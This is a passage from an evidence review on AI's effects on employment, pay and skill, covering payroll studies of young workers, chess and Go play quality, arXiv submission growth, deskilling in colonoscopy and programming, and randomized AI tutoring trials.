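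Others blame overhiring by technology companies and distortions from the pandemic, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations did boom, rising by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations up to mid-2020, but it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by late 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment below its level before the pandemic. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations changes little, so the technology sector cannot explain most of the gap.

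Education is a harder problem. The table shows the gap in employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Differences between occupations that the estimate allows for | Firms tracked since 2018 | Firms tracked since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points | 19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
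| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Allowing for education halves the gap or more, and three of the four estimates in the last two rows are too imprecise to rule out zero effect. If the pandemic damaged young graduates' education, these lower estimates are more accurate. But AI is especially good at the textbook knowledge that colleges teach, so allowing for education may also remove much of AI's effect. The two explanations are nearly impossible to separate because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

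The gap is also smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in a large government survey, an estimate consistent with no gap. The ADP clients in the sample are mostly larger firms, with a higher share of workers in exposed occupations than the economy as a whole.

Official records from employers agree better with ADP's data. In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, Tucker used records for each industry in each state and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent over ten quarters in the most exposed fifth of industries, while it remained stable in less exposed ones. Up to a quarter of the relative decline may be due to interest rates. Hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release. This timing is a problem for both sides of the debate, because the drop coincides with AI's arrival but came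 before most firms could have made much use of it.

Hiring of young people has weakened, and AI probably caused some of the decline. The interest-rate explanation has become less convincing with each new year of data, while the education explanation is still unresolved.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

Exposure ratings measure what AI could do in a job, not whether anyone uses it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked people in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, teachers and software developers, whether they used chatbots. They linked about 25,000 answers from late 2024 to Denmark's official records of earnings and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar people in the same occupation who didn't use them.

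Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 percent more than non-users without such encouragement, but they already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Since then, using a chatbot has made no detectable difference to earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent in either direction. The result was the same for daily users and for people who said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users (85 percent) said they put the saved time into other tasks. Some users moved to better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but they were too few to raise the average.

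Employment also weakened among young workers in AI-exposed occupations in Denmark. However, workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut young people's jobs more than other workplaces did. This is the best evidence against the simple explanation that firms adopted AI and stopped hiring beginners.

This evidence does not rule out every role for AI. If firms stopped hiring because they expected to need fewer people soon, those that had not adopted AI might have cut back as much as those that had, and comparing the two groups would show no difference. Humlum and Vestergaard think such spillovers were small up to 2024. Their records end in December of that year, when far fewer firms could hand a whole software task to an AI agent than can now. The comparison of individual workers also leaves out anyone who had left the 11 occupations by June 2024, although the comparison of workplaces includes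 them.

### How these findings fit together

A freelance contract often consists of a single task. If a machine does that task, the whole contract disappears, so freelancers can lose a fifth of their postings while employees in the same trade see no change in pay. Employees have other tasks to move to, and most Danish chatbot users said they did so.

The payroll and Danish studies mostly cover different workers. When a firm hires fewer beginners, the earnings of its existing staff do not change. The losses are also too small to show up in total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. An 11 percent fall among those workers removes at most about 0.6 percent of all jobs in the sample, which is less than total employment grew in an ordinary year.

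Timing explains some of the remaining difference between the American and Danish results. With the strictest controls, the American decline only becomes clear in 2024, the last year of the Danish data. But hiring in the Census Bureau's records falls as soon as ChatGPT is released, which conflicts with that later date. The timing of at least one of these declines probably reflects something other than AI.

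### Software developers

Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's report on a securities filing. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. Code contributed per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level. If people had written a tenth of that, each would have produced over four times as much as in 2024, so Claude's share is probably well above 90 percent. Anthropic may be an early example of how other employers will work, although an AI company is not a typical employer.

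Vacancies for software developers began to fall long before AI could have caused it. The job site Indeed's index of American software vacancies more than doubled between early 2020 and early 2022, then dropped to about a third below its pre-pandemic level by mid-2025. Most of the drop came before 2024. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom were probably the main causes at first. A 2022 tax change that stopped American firms from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they paid for it may also have contributed.

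Young developers' employment fell steeply, and in their February note Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute this to several causes, not AI alone. Developers who kept their jobs have done better. In the ADP data, base pay for developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than for older developers after ChatGPT, although the difference had shrunk by 2026. Some of that growth may only reflect firms hiring fewer low-paid beginners. The Dallas Fed's *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (2026) describes a similar pattern in computer systems design, where employment is falling and wages are rising, particularly for experienced workers. Danish developers reported some of the largest time savings of any occupation but no change in earnings.

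Autor and Thompson's theory predicts fewer jobs at higher pay when machines take over an occupation's inexpert tasks. If this explains what has happened to developers, then writing ordinary code is the inexpert part of their job, and deciding what to build and judging whether it works is the expert part. Ten years ago, most people would probably have called writing code the expert part. But in Autor and Thompson's model, pay also rises just before machines become able to do the remaining tasks.

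### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because he expected AI to read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, radiologists are doing well. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025, in the magazine Works in Progress), Deena Mousa reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts in 2025. Average pay was $520,000, which was 48 percent more than in 2015, or about 9 percent more after inflation.

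Hinton was more accurate about the task of reading scans than about the occupation of radiologist. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast cancer screening or to screening with AI. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software rated the risk in each image, and one radiologist read most images while two read those with the highest risk. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 that screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

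Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. The largest possible cut is 50 percent if one radiologist still looks at every image, so the software had already removed nearly all the work it could under that condition. The number of mammograms depends on how many women the screening programme invites, so cheaper reading probably wouldn't increase demand much, and Swedish radiologists who only do screening would have reason to worry.

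Few radiologists only read images. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which reading took up 36 percent of radiologists' time. Cutting reading time by 44 percent would free about 16 percent of their working time, which they could spend on procedures, advising other doctors or the growing number of scans. Because radiology is a good example of partial automation, it is weak evidence that experts keep their jobs once machines outdo them at everything.

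### What employers say they will do

Employers' plans are weaker evidence than payrolls because plans don't commit firms to anything and often change. But they can show whether firms are about to cut jobs that still appear in the statistics.

Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, ran an experiment with German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025. They asked participants how much of the work in four tax occupations could be automated, then showed a random subset the estimates of a government research institute. The institute estimated that machines could do 100 percent of core tasks for tax clerks, 80 percent for certified tax assistants, 62 percent for tax advisers and 57 percent for auditors. The employers in the experiment had guessed much lower.

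Employers who saw the figures raised their own estimates and expected higher revenue and profits, but hardly any increase in wages. Neither their hiring plans nor the number of vacancies they advertised changed. Fees for tax advice in Germany are largely fixed, so the extra revenue would have to come from serving more clients with the same staff. The experiment measured reactions to information about automation, and employers may react differently to a machine that works. Software could already do tax clerks' core tasks and firms still employed them, so a rating of 100 percent does not on its own show that an occupation will disappear.

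American human resources executives say firms are merging roles and avoiding hiring where AI can do many of the tasks, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. This agrees with the payroll data. Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He knows more than most employers about what is coming, but his company sells AI. The fall of about 11 percent among young workers in exposed jobs is far less than half, though most of the period he named is still to come.

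### From partial to full automation

Almost all these figures describe occupations where people still do part of the work, so they are most useful for showing how a decline begins. Firms stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, beginners are affected first, and the pay of existing staff may not change for years. If mathematics follows the same course, the first sign will be fewer postdocs and assistant professorships, not lower average salaries.

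The statistics are much less informative about what happens when machines do the whole job better than people. Radiologists keep more than half of the work when a machine replaces one of the two readers of each mammogram, but they would lose the rest if it replaced the other reader too. The best evidence about full replacement comes from markets where customers buy a single task, such as proofreading or a short translation. Demand there fell 20 to 50 percent below trend within months of the release of a chatbot much weaker than today's. Some demand remained, perhaps because some clients distrusted the chatbot or had not tried it.

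Nearly everyone in these studies is paid for what they produce, so the figures are relevant to mathematicians whose employers want proofs and to chess players who used to sell analysis. They offer little guidance about people paid to perform for an audience, because payroll records and freelance contracts include hardly any of them.

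## Measurements of the quality of human work

Payrolls and job postings show how many people work and what they earn, but not how good their work is. To test whether human work gets worse once machines are better, we need a record of the work and a way to grade it. Few professions have either. Chess and Go have both, because players and organizers have written down the moves of important games for generations, and engines can now grade every one of them. Players train with engines but aren't allowed to use them during games, so apart from occasional cheating, the moves are still human work.

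### Why ratings can't show a shared improvement

Elo ratings can't show whether chess players as a group have become better or worse. After each game, a player's rating changes by *K* × (*S* − *E*), where *S* is her actual score, *E* is the score predicted from the gap between the two players' ratings, and *K* sets the size of the adjustment. She gains points only by scoring higher than predicted. If all players improve or decline by the same amount, their scores still roughly match the predictions, so their ratings stay about the same.

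Ben-Moshe and Genesove avoided this problem by looking at how often games were drawn. Stronger players draw more often, presumably because they make fewer mistakes that an opponent can punish. Before the pandemic, players rated 1700 drew about 27 percent of their games with each other, while players rated 2300 drew about 40 percent. The number of draws can rise without changing ratings, because ratings respond only to total scores. If four more games in every hundred end in draws, and two of them would have been wins and two losses, a player's total stays the same.

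The two economists compared 2.9 million classical games from March 2015 to February 2020 with 0.8 million from September 2021 to November 2023. They left the remaining 0.2 million games, played during the pandemic, out of the main comparison. The median rating fell from 1951 to 1928, which should have made draws slightly less common. But the share of draws rose by about four percentage points, even between the same pairs of players.

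They then worked out which rating would have produced the later results before the pandemic.

| Rating after the pandemic | Earlier rating with similar results | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 1906 | 206 |
| 2000 | 2144 | 144 |
| 2300 | 2382 | 82 |

A rating of 2000 put a player ahead of 75 percent of the earlier players, and a rating of 2144 ahead of 88 percent. Yet the order of the players hardly changed. A player's rank before the pandemic predicted their rank three years later about as well as it had in ordinary times, so no small group of engine users had pulled ahead of the rest. Ben-Moshe and Genesove think these results are consistent with players at all levels using the better engines, with the weaker ones gaining most.

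The engine they have in mind, Stockfish 12, was about 130 points stronger than the version before it. Players had sometimes doubted earlier engines' judgement of slow, closed positions, but Stockfish 12 removed nearly all of that doubt. Players preparing for a game could then trust the engine's judgement and try to understand the reasons for it.

### How much of the gain is real

If the table is taken literally, a player rated 2000 in 2022 would have scored about 70 percent against a player rated 2000 in 2019. That would be a very large improvement for three years, and some of it probably has other causes. Ben-Moshe and Genesove had data only on results, not on moves or engine use, and the new engine appeared during the pandemic break. Players might have come back more cautious, readier to agree to a draw, or with different openings from months of playing online. Any of these changes could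 produce more draws without better chess.

Some explanations look unlikely. If players had just been rusty, the effect should have worn off, but the draw rate was still rising slowly in 2023. Ben-Moshe and Genesove found no rule change that would explain the effect. Their conversion formula, fitted only to draws, also explains more than 90 percent of the change in wins for White and for Black. This check is weaker than it sounds, because the shares of draws, White wins and Black wins must add up to 100 percent.

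The least certain finding is that weaker players gained more. If they did, favourites should have started to score less against them. Across all games, favourites did score less, by about 0.03 points a game when the favourite was 200 points ahead and the two ratings averaged 2000. But when the same pairs met again, favourites scored almost as well as before. In March 2024, FIDE also raised ratings below 2000, by 120 points for a player rated 1700, because it was concerned that they had sunk too low. Ratings can sink when many fast-improving children join, whatever engines they use.

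Even if the gain is smaller than the table implies, it is still evidence against the claim that human play gets worse. But the data begin in 2015, long after machines had overtaken people, so they only show what happened when an already superhuman tool got better.

### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Superhuman programs arrived in Go at a clear date. Go games almost never end in a draw, so draw rates can't measure the quality of play, but researchers have graded the moves themselves. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. For each move, they used the superhuman program KataGo to simulate 10,000 ways the game could go, and compared the winning chances after the professional's move with those after the program's choice.

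The quality of professional Go play was nearly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs over the following year. The comparison controls for differences between individual players, so the rise is not simply due to better players entering the profession.

Players also became more original. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their records. This move tends to come later as more games are recorded, but after 2016 it suddenly came earlier. Before AlphaGo, these new moves scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than familiar ones, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, which nearly closed the gap.

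Shin and colleagues tested whether the professionals had only memorized the program's moves. About 40 percent of the professionals' moves matched the program's first choice, but the other 60 percent showed a similar improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also got better, although by move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, where memory is not much help. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred line improved too. Memorizing surely explains some of the gain, especially in the first few moves, but not all of it.

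The study has no comparison group of professionals who never saw the programs, so it relies on timing to link the programs to the improvement. The timing is persuasive, because little else happened in 2016 that could have ended 66 years of stagnation. However, the study covers only the first 60 moves, and professional games often last more than 200. Shin and colleagues chose that limit because people seem to learn from AI mainly early in the game, so the average improvement over whole games is probably smaller.

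KataGo's ratings could also favour players who have adopted a machine's style. *Game Intelligence* (2023) points out that engines evaluate a position as if engines would play the rest of the game. The best move between two machines may be a poor choice between two tired people. But KataGo is so much stronger than any professional that moves it rates much higher should usually be better.

### Errors in chess over a century

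Grading chess moves works in much the same way. An engine gives each position a value in pawns, and a player's error is the value of the best move minus the value of the move she made. The total pawn loss is the sum of these errors over a game, which is zero for a perfect game. In *AI-powered mechanisms as judges*, Anbarci and Ismail (2024) proposed using this total to settle tied matches. They tried out the idea by having Stockfish 16 grade about 25,000 grandmaster moves from world championship matches between 1910 and 2018.

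They list the totals for nine tied matches. Dividing each total by the number of games and players makes the matches comparable.

| Tied match | Average pawn loss per player per game |
|---|---|
| 1910, Schlechter–Lasker | 10.1 |
| 1951, Botvinnik–Bronstein | 8.1 |
| 1954, Botvinnik–Smyslov | 4.9 |
| 1987, Kasparov–Karpov | 3.8 |
| 2004, Leko–Kramnik | 5.0 |
| 2006, Topalov–Kramnik | 11.3 |
| 2012, Anand–Gelfand | 3.6 |
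| 2016, Karjakin–Carlsen | 3.4 |
| 2018, Carlsen–Caruana | 2.3 |

The last three matches have the fewest errors in the table, and in 2018 both players lost only about 0.04 pawns per move. Standards at the very top have clearly not collapsed. But most of the improvement came before engines were strong. Errors fell by more than half between 1910 and 1987, and the 2012 and 2016 matches had only slightly fewer errors than the 1987 match.

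The 2006 figure shows how rough the measure is. One player lost 41 pawns over the match and the other lost 230. *Game Intelligence* explains that an error in a winning position is generally very different from an equally large one in a level position. If a player who is already winning easily misses an even faster win, the engine may record a loss of several pawns for a mistake that has no effect on the result. A handful of such moves could account for most of the 230.

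Shorter games also give players fewer chances to err. Modern openings make players look more accurate too, because the total includes moves they prepared at home with an engine. *Game Intelligence* describes a study of remote play that left out the first 15 moves of each game for this reason. Some of the improvement since 1987 may therefore come from engine moves that players memorized.

Other records also show that play was improving well before engines arrived. In the first title match, in 1886, 75 percent of the games had a winner, compared with less than 25 percent of the classical games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) attributes this to modern players making far fewer mistakes. *Move-by-move dynamics of the advantage in chess matches* (2012) followed top-level games over 150 years and found that White's advantage from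 moving first had grown, apparently because players had collectively learned to use it. Nobody can say how much engines added to the improvement, because modern chess can't be compared with a version that never had them.

### Correspondence chess

All these players had to make their own moves in the end, but correspondence players can let an engine run for days before replying. Their moves are probably the best that people have ever submitted in competition, but it is hard to identify the human contribution.

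Decisive games have become rarer in correspondence chess. Alexander Dronov won the world championship that ran from 2015 to 2018 with three wins and 13 draws. According to his Chess.com obituary, *Alexander Dronov, 1946-2023, three-times World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a player has to prove a 3600-rated engine wrong to win such a game. In the 32nd championship, which ended in October 2022, 119 of the 136 games were drawn. One player lost 13 of the other 17, according to the forum post *32nd iccf wc statistics*, and only four of the 120 games without him had a winner.

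The championship with 126 draws that Häggström describes came next. It had 17 players, so each had 16 games. Dronov died during the tournament after drawing six of his, and the organizers awarded the other ten to his opponents. Those were the only wins in the event. The ten players who shared the title must have been the ten whose games against Dronov were unfinished, so the result had nothing to do with how well anyone played.

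By the measures used so far, this was superb chess, because every game was drawn and nobody made a losing mistake. But a high draw rate is evidence of human skill only when people choose the moves. The same problem arises in any other field where we see only the finished product, because better results from experts who use AI could mean that the experts have improved or that they have stopped contributing.

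Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd championship on tie-break with two wins and 14 draws, wrote in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that he was as worried about what his experience implied for other activities as he was excited about the title. Centaur chess, in which a person and an engine play as a team, had already died out in the late 2010s, according to Häggström. The human partner presumably had less and less to add as engines improved.

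A smaller loss, in ordinary tournament chess, is the decline of the friendly post-mortem, in which opponents go over their game together. Häggström regrets that many players now just check the engine's evaluation. Their conclusions are probably more accurate, but they get less practice at analysing games.

### More papers, and thinner ones

Readers of published research often can't tell how much of a paper a person wrote. The best-documented complaints concern arXiv, a website where physicists, mathematicians, computer scientists and others post papers, usually before peer review. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), written on arXiv's behalf, explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers,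 and that AI has put this in doubt. It calls the new rule a stopgap.

| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 | 42,152 |

Submissions took eight years to double and then doubled again in two. At the earlier rate of growth, researchers would have submitted about 24,700 papers in September 2026, roughly 15,700 fewer than they did. Nobody knows how many of the extra papers were written by AI. It may have helped with many of them in other ways, since researchers also use it to write code, analyse data and design experiments.

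The volunteers who screen arXiv's papers think quality has suffered. In its announcement, quoted in Gault (2026), arXiv complains of "thin papers of narrow scope", single studies split into several papers, and dense texts written by AI. September's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. arXiv had already stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science, made it harder for newcomers to submit, and threatened year-long bans for submitting careless AI-written work.

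These complaints could be accurate even if no researcher is doing worse work than before. If a field produces 100 solid papers a month and AI makes it easy to add 100 thin ones, the average paper gets worse, but the first 100 are as good as they were. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, described something like this when he told Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors send in a large number of low-quality papers. Cutting one study into several papers is different, because the same person's papers do get thinner, though the research behind them may not.

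Submissions in the first month under the limit complicate Dietterich's explanation. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that October's submissions set a record, 4 percent above September's. If arXiv enforced the limit strictly, at least 21,000 people must have submitted something that month. Either the heaviest submitters had accounted for less of the growth than the moderators believed, or they found a way round the limit. The blogger telescoper (2026) had predicted the day after the announcement that they would get round it. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns.

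Some researchers object to treating the extra papers as a problem. Avasthi (2026) argues that AI lets people get from a question to a result in days instead of months, and that the work is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. She thinks the limit makes the pace of science depend on the spare time of volunteers. Some of the growth is surely good work done faster. But her argument depends on people judging the results, and a moderator with a dense, machine-written paper and a long queue can't easily check whether the author has done so.

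The arXiv figures are good evidence of more machine-assisted writing, and the moderators' reports are fair evidence that much of it is poor. Both are weak evidence that researchers themselves have got worse. To show that, specialists would have to grade a mix of old and new papers by researchers who were publishing before 2022, without knowing the dates. The arXiv totals are an especially poor guide to mathematicians because they combine all subjects, and submissions in the AI category alone grew more than sixfold in two years.

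The volume of thin papers can still harm good work. Dietterich says that careful authors' papers now sometimes wait days or weeks while moderators deal with the rest. The time specialists spend rejecting thin papers also leaves them less time to read good ones.

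## Experiments and models on skill loss and training

Chess and Go professionals have played better since they began training with superhuman programs, but they still have to choose their own moves in tournaments. A doctor or a programmer can let a machine help with the real work every day. Human work could then get worse in two ways. Experts may lose skills they no longer use, and newcomers may never learn those skills, because AI does their exercises for them or because nobody pays beginners for simple work any more.

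### Experienced doctors after a few months with AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors' performance is measured partly by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres began to use AI that detects these growths. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after that change. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

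The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, since HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The patients' age and sex don't explain it either, since the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 27 percent when calculated from the raw counts and by 31 percent after adjustment for age and sex.

But the study is observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never worked with AI. Other changes over the same few months, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of routine check-ups and patients with symptoms, could have lowered the rate. After the AI arrived, the centres chose at random which examinations would use it, so examinations with and without AI are comparable within that later period. The earlier patients may still differ from the later ones.

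A few months also seems a short time for doctors to forget something they have done 2,000 times. They may have searched less carefully because they had got used to the software's prompts, and Budzyń and colleagues themselves describe an effect on "behaviour". Missed adenomas harm patients either way, but bad habits might disappear after a few weeks without AI, while a lost skill would need retraining. A good test would be to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year and then assess all of them without it. Results from such a trial are hard to find.

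### Programmers learning something new

The evidence on learners is better because researchers can assign them to use AI or not. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library they didn't know. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code whenever they asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

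The engineers who used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and those who didn't averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme released the study. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had little commercial reason to want this result.

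Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the engineers' screens and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
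| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69 percent, about the same as the engineers without AI, and took about 23 minutes, compared with 25. The other 12 averaged 33 percent, so half of the AI users account for the whole gap. But the engineers chose how they worked, and the better programmers may have asked better questions.

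Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, objects to treating the trial as proof that AI makes its users slower and dumber. The objection is fair because the quiz, given minutes after the task, can't show what anyone would know after a month of using Trio at work.

A study of competitive programmers covers a much longer period but lacks random assignment. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and looked in their records for signs that AI had replaced practice. Stronger signs were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to the teams of two leading student contests. Those contests ban AI, so they may select people who use it without letting it replace their practice. If the same is true elsewhere, the best young experts could be as good as ever while the group just below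 them gets weaker.

### Whole courses with an AI tutor

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 30 instructors and 2,379 students at the University of Maryland. Classes taught by randomly chosen instructors got an AI study assistant. Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

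However, Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, reports that only 15 percent of the students used the assistant, and that the university is still holding off on a wider release. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, thinks such a large loss from so little use is implausible, and simple arithmetic supports him. If the assistant harmed only its users, and they made up 15 percent of these classes, they would have had to lose an average of about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1 percent.

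The assistant may have affected other students indirectly, for example by making them feel free to use ChatGPT for coursework. Or the instructors who got it may have happened to grade more strictly, which is quite possible with only 30 of them. The conference version, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports a loss of 0.29 standard deviations across all courses, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutoring harms learning, but better evidence of how students use an assistant when its use is optional. Almost three quarters of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7 percent were for feedback on their own work.

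Two other trials from 2026 found gains about as large as Maryland's loss. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reported that eight weeks of teacher-led work with the company's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, or more than a year of typical progress. Stronger students gained most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between them and weaker students.

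In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors design AI tools for their own courses, then randomly assigned classes to get the tools immediately or a term later. Scores on supervised exams without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations for the average class and 0.32 for the average student, compared with about 0.10 for a typical school intervention. But the instructors were volunteers, and the estimate for classes is compatible with effects from 0.02 to 0.51. They also excluded ten course terms in which students could have used AI in the exam. The exclusion makes sense, but Li and colleagues decided on it after the trial had begun.

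### Practising against chess computers

Chess players were among the first people to train with a machine. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied early chess computers, which reached different players at different times. Players improved once they had access to one, because it could replace scarce human training partners. But people who practised against a computer didn't encounter typical human mistakes, so they didn't learn to exploit them.

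A player who practices against a chess computer still has to find every move on her own side. Players can also use modern engines to look up the best move, but weaker players may benefit less from that. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, models the chance that a player finds the best move as 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)). Here Δ is the best move's lead over the second best, in hundredths of a pawn, and Δ₀ is the smallest difference the player can reliably notice, about 10 for an expert and 100 for a beginner.

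With a lead of half a pawn, the formula gives the expert a 99 percent chance of finding the move and the beginner 62 percent. An engine's evaluation usually depends on a long sequence of such moves. Over eight of them, counting both sides' moves, the expert's chance of finding them all is about 95 percent and the beginner's is 2 percent. Knowing from an engine that she is winning may therefore not help a beginner to win. These figures come from a formula, and Barthelemy did not test any beginners. Ben-Moshe and Genesove's draw rates suggest that weaker players did gain from better engines, though that was their least certain result.

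Machines can apparently also teach these games well. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Bao and colleagues in which AI replaced the human instructors in online Go lessons. Pupils learned more from the AI, and the gap between boys and girls disappeared.

That is good for learners but bad for Go professionals who teach for a living. *StudentBench* (2026) reports that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. But it counts differences of up to 0.25 standard deviations as equivalent, which is about as large as the whole benefit of AI in Sierra Leone.

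### What separates gains from losses

The most popular explanation is that AI helps people who have already tried the problem and harms those who ask for the answer straight away. Most instructors in Li and colleagues' trial made students attempt problems and explain their reasoning before the AI gave answers. In Maryland, only two instructors had the assistant set at the end of the term to guide students towards an answer instead of supplying it. Fischer and colleagues also cite Bastani and colleagues (2025), who found that secondary-school pupils did worse in mathematics exams after practising with ordinary GPT-4, but not after practising with a version instructed to avoid direct answers.

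Fischer and colleagues expected a similar result when they tested the order directly. They gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study an economics text. One group could use an AI tutor throughout, another had to read alone for ten minutes before using it, and a third had only the text. On a test without AI, the students with unlimited access scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the text. The group that read first scored 0.21 standard deviations lower than the group with unlimited access, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.066). Students who had to wait sent a burst of long questions as soon as they could, while those with unlimited access gradually worked the tutor into their reading.

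This result doesn't refute the rule, because reading a text is different from attempting a problem, but it suggests that the order matters less than who does the thinking. The two engineers with the highest scores in Shen and Tamkin's trial got the code from the AI first and then figured out how it worked.

Somebody also has to make sure learners do the work. In two trials with primary-school pupils, *Access is Not Enough* found that nearly half of the children without an adult tutor beside them never opened the AI reading program, although the school had set time aside for it. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes a maths program in Arizona where teachers assigned the problems. Half of the 6,000 pupils did at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who did fewer. But they may have been keener on maths to begin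 with.

An expert field can therefore probably use AI in training without harming its beginners, if someone organizes the training. Employers have less reason than schools to organize it, because they pay for finished work. For example, a junior programmer with a deadline gains nothing that week by working out why the code runs.

Ordinary statistics would not reveal damage to learning quickly. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the data now collected on AI mostly describe how people use skills they already have, and seldom what the next generation is learning. It does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

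### A model of knowledge passed from experts to novices

Every learner in these trials had a place on a course or a task to practise on. Young workers may have neither, since employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen in the jobs most exposed to AI. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models what happens to a profession when machines take over its entry-level tasks. In the model, later generations can be worse off even if every beginner still finds a job.

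The model is about tacit knowledge, skills that people can't write down and so have to learn by working with someone who has them. Everyone is a novice for one period and an expert for the next. An expert needs several novices to do routine tasks, and each novice ends up exactly as skilled as the expert she worked for.

Suppose a profession has 100 experts and 100 novices, and each expert's project needs two novices. The best 50 experts hire all the novices, so the whole next generation learns from them. Then machines take over some routine tasks, so four projects need five novices instead of eight. The best 50 experts now hire about 62 novices. The other 38 work for experts ranked 51 to 80, who had no novices before.

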